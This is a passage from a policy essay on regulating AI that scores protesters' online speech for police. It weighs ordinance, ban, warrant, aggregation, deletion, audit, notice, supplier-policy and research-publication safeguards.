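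Local surveillance ordinances are the rules most likely to cover both products. Santa Clara County, California, passed an early one in 2016, and Seattle, Oakland and others followed. Typically, police must publish a policy and get the elected council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. Oakland defines that technology to include software meant mainly to collect or analyse information that can be associated with an individual or group, so the ordinance should cover a program that scores a campaign. But most American cities have no such law, and where one exists, a fusion centre or federal agency could still run the software and pass the alerts to local police.

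### Banning the scoring of speech

*Stop the Chill* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that Congress bar police forces that receive federal money from using or buying AI that analyses the sentiment of whole populations' online speech. The group distinguishes following a suspect's public posts from scanning everyone's posts and flagging viewpoints. It argues that both sides of politics have reason to worry, citing a US Postal Service programme that in 2021 tracked right-wing accounts discussing protests against lockdowns and 5G phone masts.

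The proposal addresses the chilling effect directly, because it stops the collection and not just its misuse. But the company could get around the wording by saying that its software detects moral judgement rather than sentiment, or that followers of forty activist pages are not a "whole population", even though that narrower target would be worse for the activists. A better definition would cover any automated scoring of opinion, emotion or moral judgement in lawful speech, whatever the vendor calls it and however many people are scored.

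*PI's submission the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom assembly 2023* (Privacy International, 2023) calls for a law against protest surveillance based on political opinion, religion and similar grounds, and a complete ban on predictive policing. In Britain, Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance* (2026) describes a coalition that also wants to end predictive policing. Meanwhile, the Home Office plans to spend £115 million on AI for police forces in England and Wales.

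Police would object that a total ban on automated reading could make them miss real threats among millions of posts. This objection is serious because a threat against Councillor Reed may appear in a reply that no officer would open. A ban could include an exception for software that looks for statements of intent to harm a person or damage a place, with an officer reading each result. Agencies would be tempted to stretch that exception, much as ICE did when it asked for counts of negative posts alongside threats. If moral scores were banned, police would lose a forecast whose benefit nobody has measured.

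### Warrants and reasonable suspicion

Rules like Part 23 suggest another approach, in which police could monitor a named person only with reasonable suspicion of a crime and would need a judge's warrant for more intrusive steps. This would protect the twelve organisers from a file built on their opinions. It fits the distinction that Americans for Responsible Innovation draws between a suspect and a dragnet. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Social Media* (2019) also supports stronger safeguards because, it argues, monitoring curtails speech and there is little evidence that it works.

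A forecast of protest violence scores a whole city and involves no individual suspect. A rule requiring suspicion would therefore forbid the forecast if it applied to collecting posts, and would not affect it if it applied only to opening a file. Applying the rule to collection would protect many more people, but it would also stop police from reading a march's public event page without a suspect, and they need that page to plan for traffic and rival groups. A sensible rule would let officers read event announcements by hand but require suspicion for automated collection or any search by name.

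Police forces could also use the score to manufacture suspicion. An officer might write that an organiser's "elevated risk rating" justified reading her private messages. To prevent this, the law would have to bar police from giving any weight to a score based on protected speech when establishing suspicion.

### Aggregate data and deletion

Limiting police to aggregate data is the compromise most attractive to researchers and vendors, and the Commission's draft guidelines encourage it by not treating analysis without personal data as profiling. This limit would keep names off watch lists, but it would not stop police from sending a riot squad to a peaceful march, and people who knew their posts were being counted might still stop speaking out.

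Totals can also reveal information about individuals. Suppose an officer asks how many moral posts the campaign's followers wrote and gets 412. He asks again, leaving out one organiser, and gets 395, so she wrote 17. Requiring a minimum group size does not prevent this, because both groups are large.

Software can use a technique called differential privacy to give police a total number of authors while hiding whether any one person is in the count. It counts each author once, so that one person changes the total by at most one, and then adds a random error of about 10, which hardly matters to a commander when the total is 700. If the software drew a fresh error each time, somebody who repeated the question 400 times could average the answers and reduce the typical error to about 0.5 (10 ÷ √400), so the system also has to limit the number of queries. The total does not tell police who is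 planning violence, which is a reason to investigate specific threats separately.

Deletion deadlines address records like Catt's, which are kept after any reason for keeping them has gone. The European court's objection to open-ended retention supports such deadlines in Europe, and Part 23's five-year limit is an American example. A force can evade a deadline by renewing every record at each review, by copying records to another agency, or by deleting the posts and keeping the scores. Deadlines should therefore also apply to copies and anything derived from the posts.

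Deleting data has a drawback, because police and auditors need past records, as Hancock did when she assessed the direct-action group. A force could address this by keeping records of events but not of people. It could delete posts and account names after 30 days and keep the hourly totals, its forecasts, and a record of what happened at each march. Those are enough to work out how many alarms were false.

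### Published tests and independent audit

Under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must test its accuracy and tell the buyer the result. The maker does not have to tell the public. Police register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. These requirements would probably not apply to the city score. Privacy International's proposal that police consult the public before acquiring new technology would work better if residents could read test results first.

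Two cases show why early tests matter. Dutch probation officers used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year before an investigation found that it misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases, or about 11,000 a year if that share was typical. In Britain, Wired reported in 2020 that police had developed software to predict who would commit gun and knife violence, and believed it was up to 75% accurate. Before using it on anybody, they found a coding error, and the figure fell below 20%.

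A published figure can still mislead if the vendor chooses accuracy, which looks high whenever violence is rare. The law should require vendors to publish precision and the share of violent protests missed, alongside the results of a simple forecast based on facts police already have. Vendors would object that publication exposes trade secrets, and police would object that it teaches violent groups what to avoid. These objections apply to publishing the model itself, but error rates reveal neither its code nor its word list.

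An independent audit would check whether police use the system as they said they would. The UN committee calls for independent and transparent oversight of every body involved with assemblies. An ethics committee reviewed the British violence software and rejected it, but the committee could only advise. In the EU, bodies that protect fundamental rights may request documents about AI systems, but since the 2026 amendments they must obtain them through the authority that supervises the AI market. Few such documents exist for products outside the high-risk category.

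An auditor who sees only what the force hands over may miss a great deal. After the British courts had ruled in Catt's case, it emerged that the police held more records about him than they had disclosed. Auditors therefore need direct access to the databases and logs, including the contractor's. Police would worry about exposing sources, but using security-cleared auditors could address this. Small forces could fairly object to the cost, though a force that cannot afford the audit may be unable to justify the software.

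### Separating safety planning from enforcement

If the city score went to the hospital or the city's emergency planners but not to the police, a false alarm would mostly mean sending medics to a peaceful march. Some products are already meant for such users, like the crowd forecasts for emergency managers described at the beginning. No organisation seems to have formally proposed this arrangement for moral-language forecasts, but it fits the duty to facilitate assemblies, which the UN committee says may include closing streets, redirecting traffic and providing security.

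It would be hard to keep planners' scores from the police. Police often close the streets for a march, and a planner who sees a high score may tell a friend on the force. In the United States, fusion centres exist to share this kind of information. The law would have to bar using the score as evidence, as grounds for a stop or as a reason to restrict the march, which would remove much of the incentive to pass it on.

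Police would object more strongly to limits on sharing alerts between departments than to most safeguards. They have a duty to protect people, and after agencies missed warnings before 6 January 2021, no chief would want to learn that another department had held back an alert. An exception for specific threats against people or places meets most of this concern. Police will already know the remaining information, which is that many people in town are angry.

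### Notice and redress

Catt learned what the police held about him because he asked for his data, which most people never do. If police had to notify the people they score, and those people could challenge the score and have it erased, the twelve organisers would have a remedy before a visit or an arrest. The UN committee already expects states to provide timely access to remedies before, during and after an assembly.

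Police would object that notice warns suspects, and EU rules let them delay or withhold it to protect an investigation. They could evade the duty to notify by calling everything an investigation. Setting a date after which notice is compulsory, unless a judge extends it, would make that harder. The city score doesn't single out anyone to notify, so the equivalent is a public notice that the system exists, with a right for any resident or local group to challenge it. In the United States, Congress or a state would have to create that right expressly for it to be of much use, because under *Laird* a chilling effect alone does not give people standing to sue in federal court.

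### Limits set by suppliers

Platforms and AI companies can refuse to supply what a police force needs. But as already described, the platforms' bans on surveillance do little to stop a contractor from reading public pages.

AI developers have added their own restrictions. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy prohibited predictive policing, which on a plain reading would cover the city score. OpenAI's 2025 policy prohibited predicting an individual's risk of offending solely from personal traits or profiling. This is close to the wording of the AI Act, so it leaves a similar gap for forecasts about events. Developers also have to notice breaches to enforce these terms, but a request to label a batch of posts as moral or not looks the same whether it comes from a police contractor or a psychology student.

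The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed how a government can respond to such terms. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic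 has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The government's argument has some force, since elected officials and courts, not a company, should decide what surveillance is lawful. But American law allows the mass analysis of public posts almost by default, so removing a supplier's terms may leave no limit at all. A town's police force lacks the government's power over suppliers and would probably just switch to another. It would have many options for detecting moral language. Fu and Rizoiu's detector modifies a Llama model that anyone can download, and the Baltimore researchers used a small neural network of their own in 2018.

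### Publishing the research

Researchers decide how easy their classifiers are to copy, and the usual ethics review gives them little help with that decision. Under the US rules for research on human subjects, a study of public posts is often exempt from full review. When a board does review such a study, it is not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, including effects on public policy. A board could therefore consider whether the Baltimore tweets exposed the people who wrote them, but not how police might use the results.

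The EU's AI Act does not cover research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory could therefore build the city score with few AI-specific duties. The sealed trial suggested earlier would involve real marches, so the Act might apply to it if the system counted as high-risk. Data protection law applies in both cases.

Publishing code and data matters most when a study's claims are weak, because other researchers can then test them. Without Mooijman and Hoover's code and data, nobody could check whether the link between tweets and arrests reflects the time of day. Withholding a simple classifier also protects little when a language model can do much the same job from a prompt. But a finished model with instructions saves a police contractor time and gives its product scientific credibility. The hostile-discourse classifier was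 released for this kind of reuse, in early-warning systems.

These arguments apply to different materials, so researchers can publish some and withhold others. The hourly totals, the analysis code and the failed tests help critics most and expose nobody. Labelled posts are riskier, even when researchers share only ID numbers, because anyone who uses an ID to retrieve a post also finds its author. Gallacher's decision to keep no names is a good precedent, although it limited what the study could show.

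Some developers release models under licences that forbid particular uses. The OpenRAIL licences, for example, prohibit using a model in law enforcement to predict by "text profiling" that someone will commit a crime. To enforce this, the model's owner must discover the breach and sue the police force, which few university laboratories would do. A plain statement beside the download of what the model cannot forecast might be more effective, because a defence lawyer or a city councillor could quote it.
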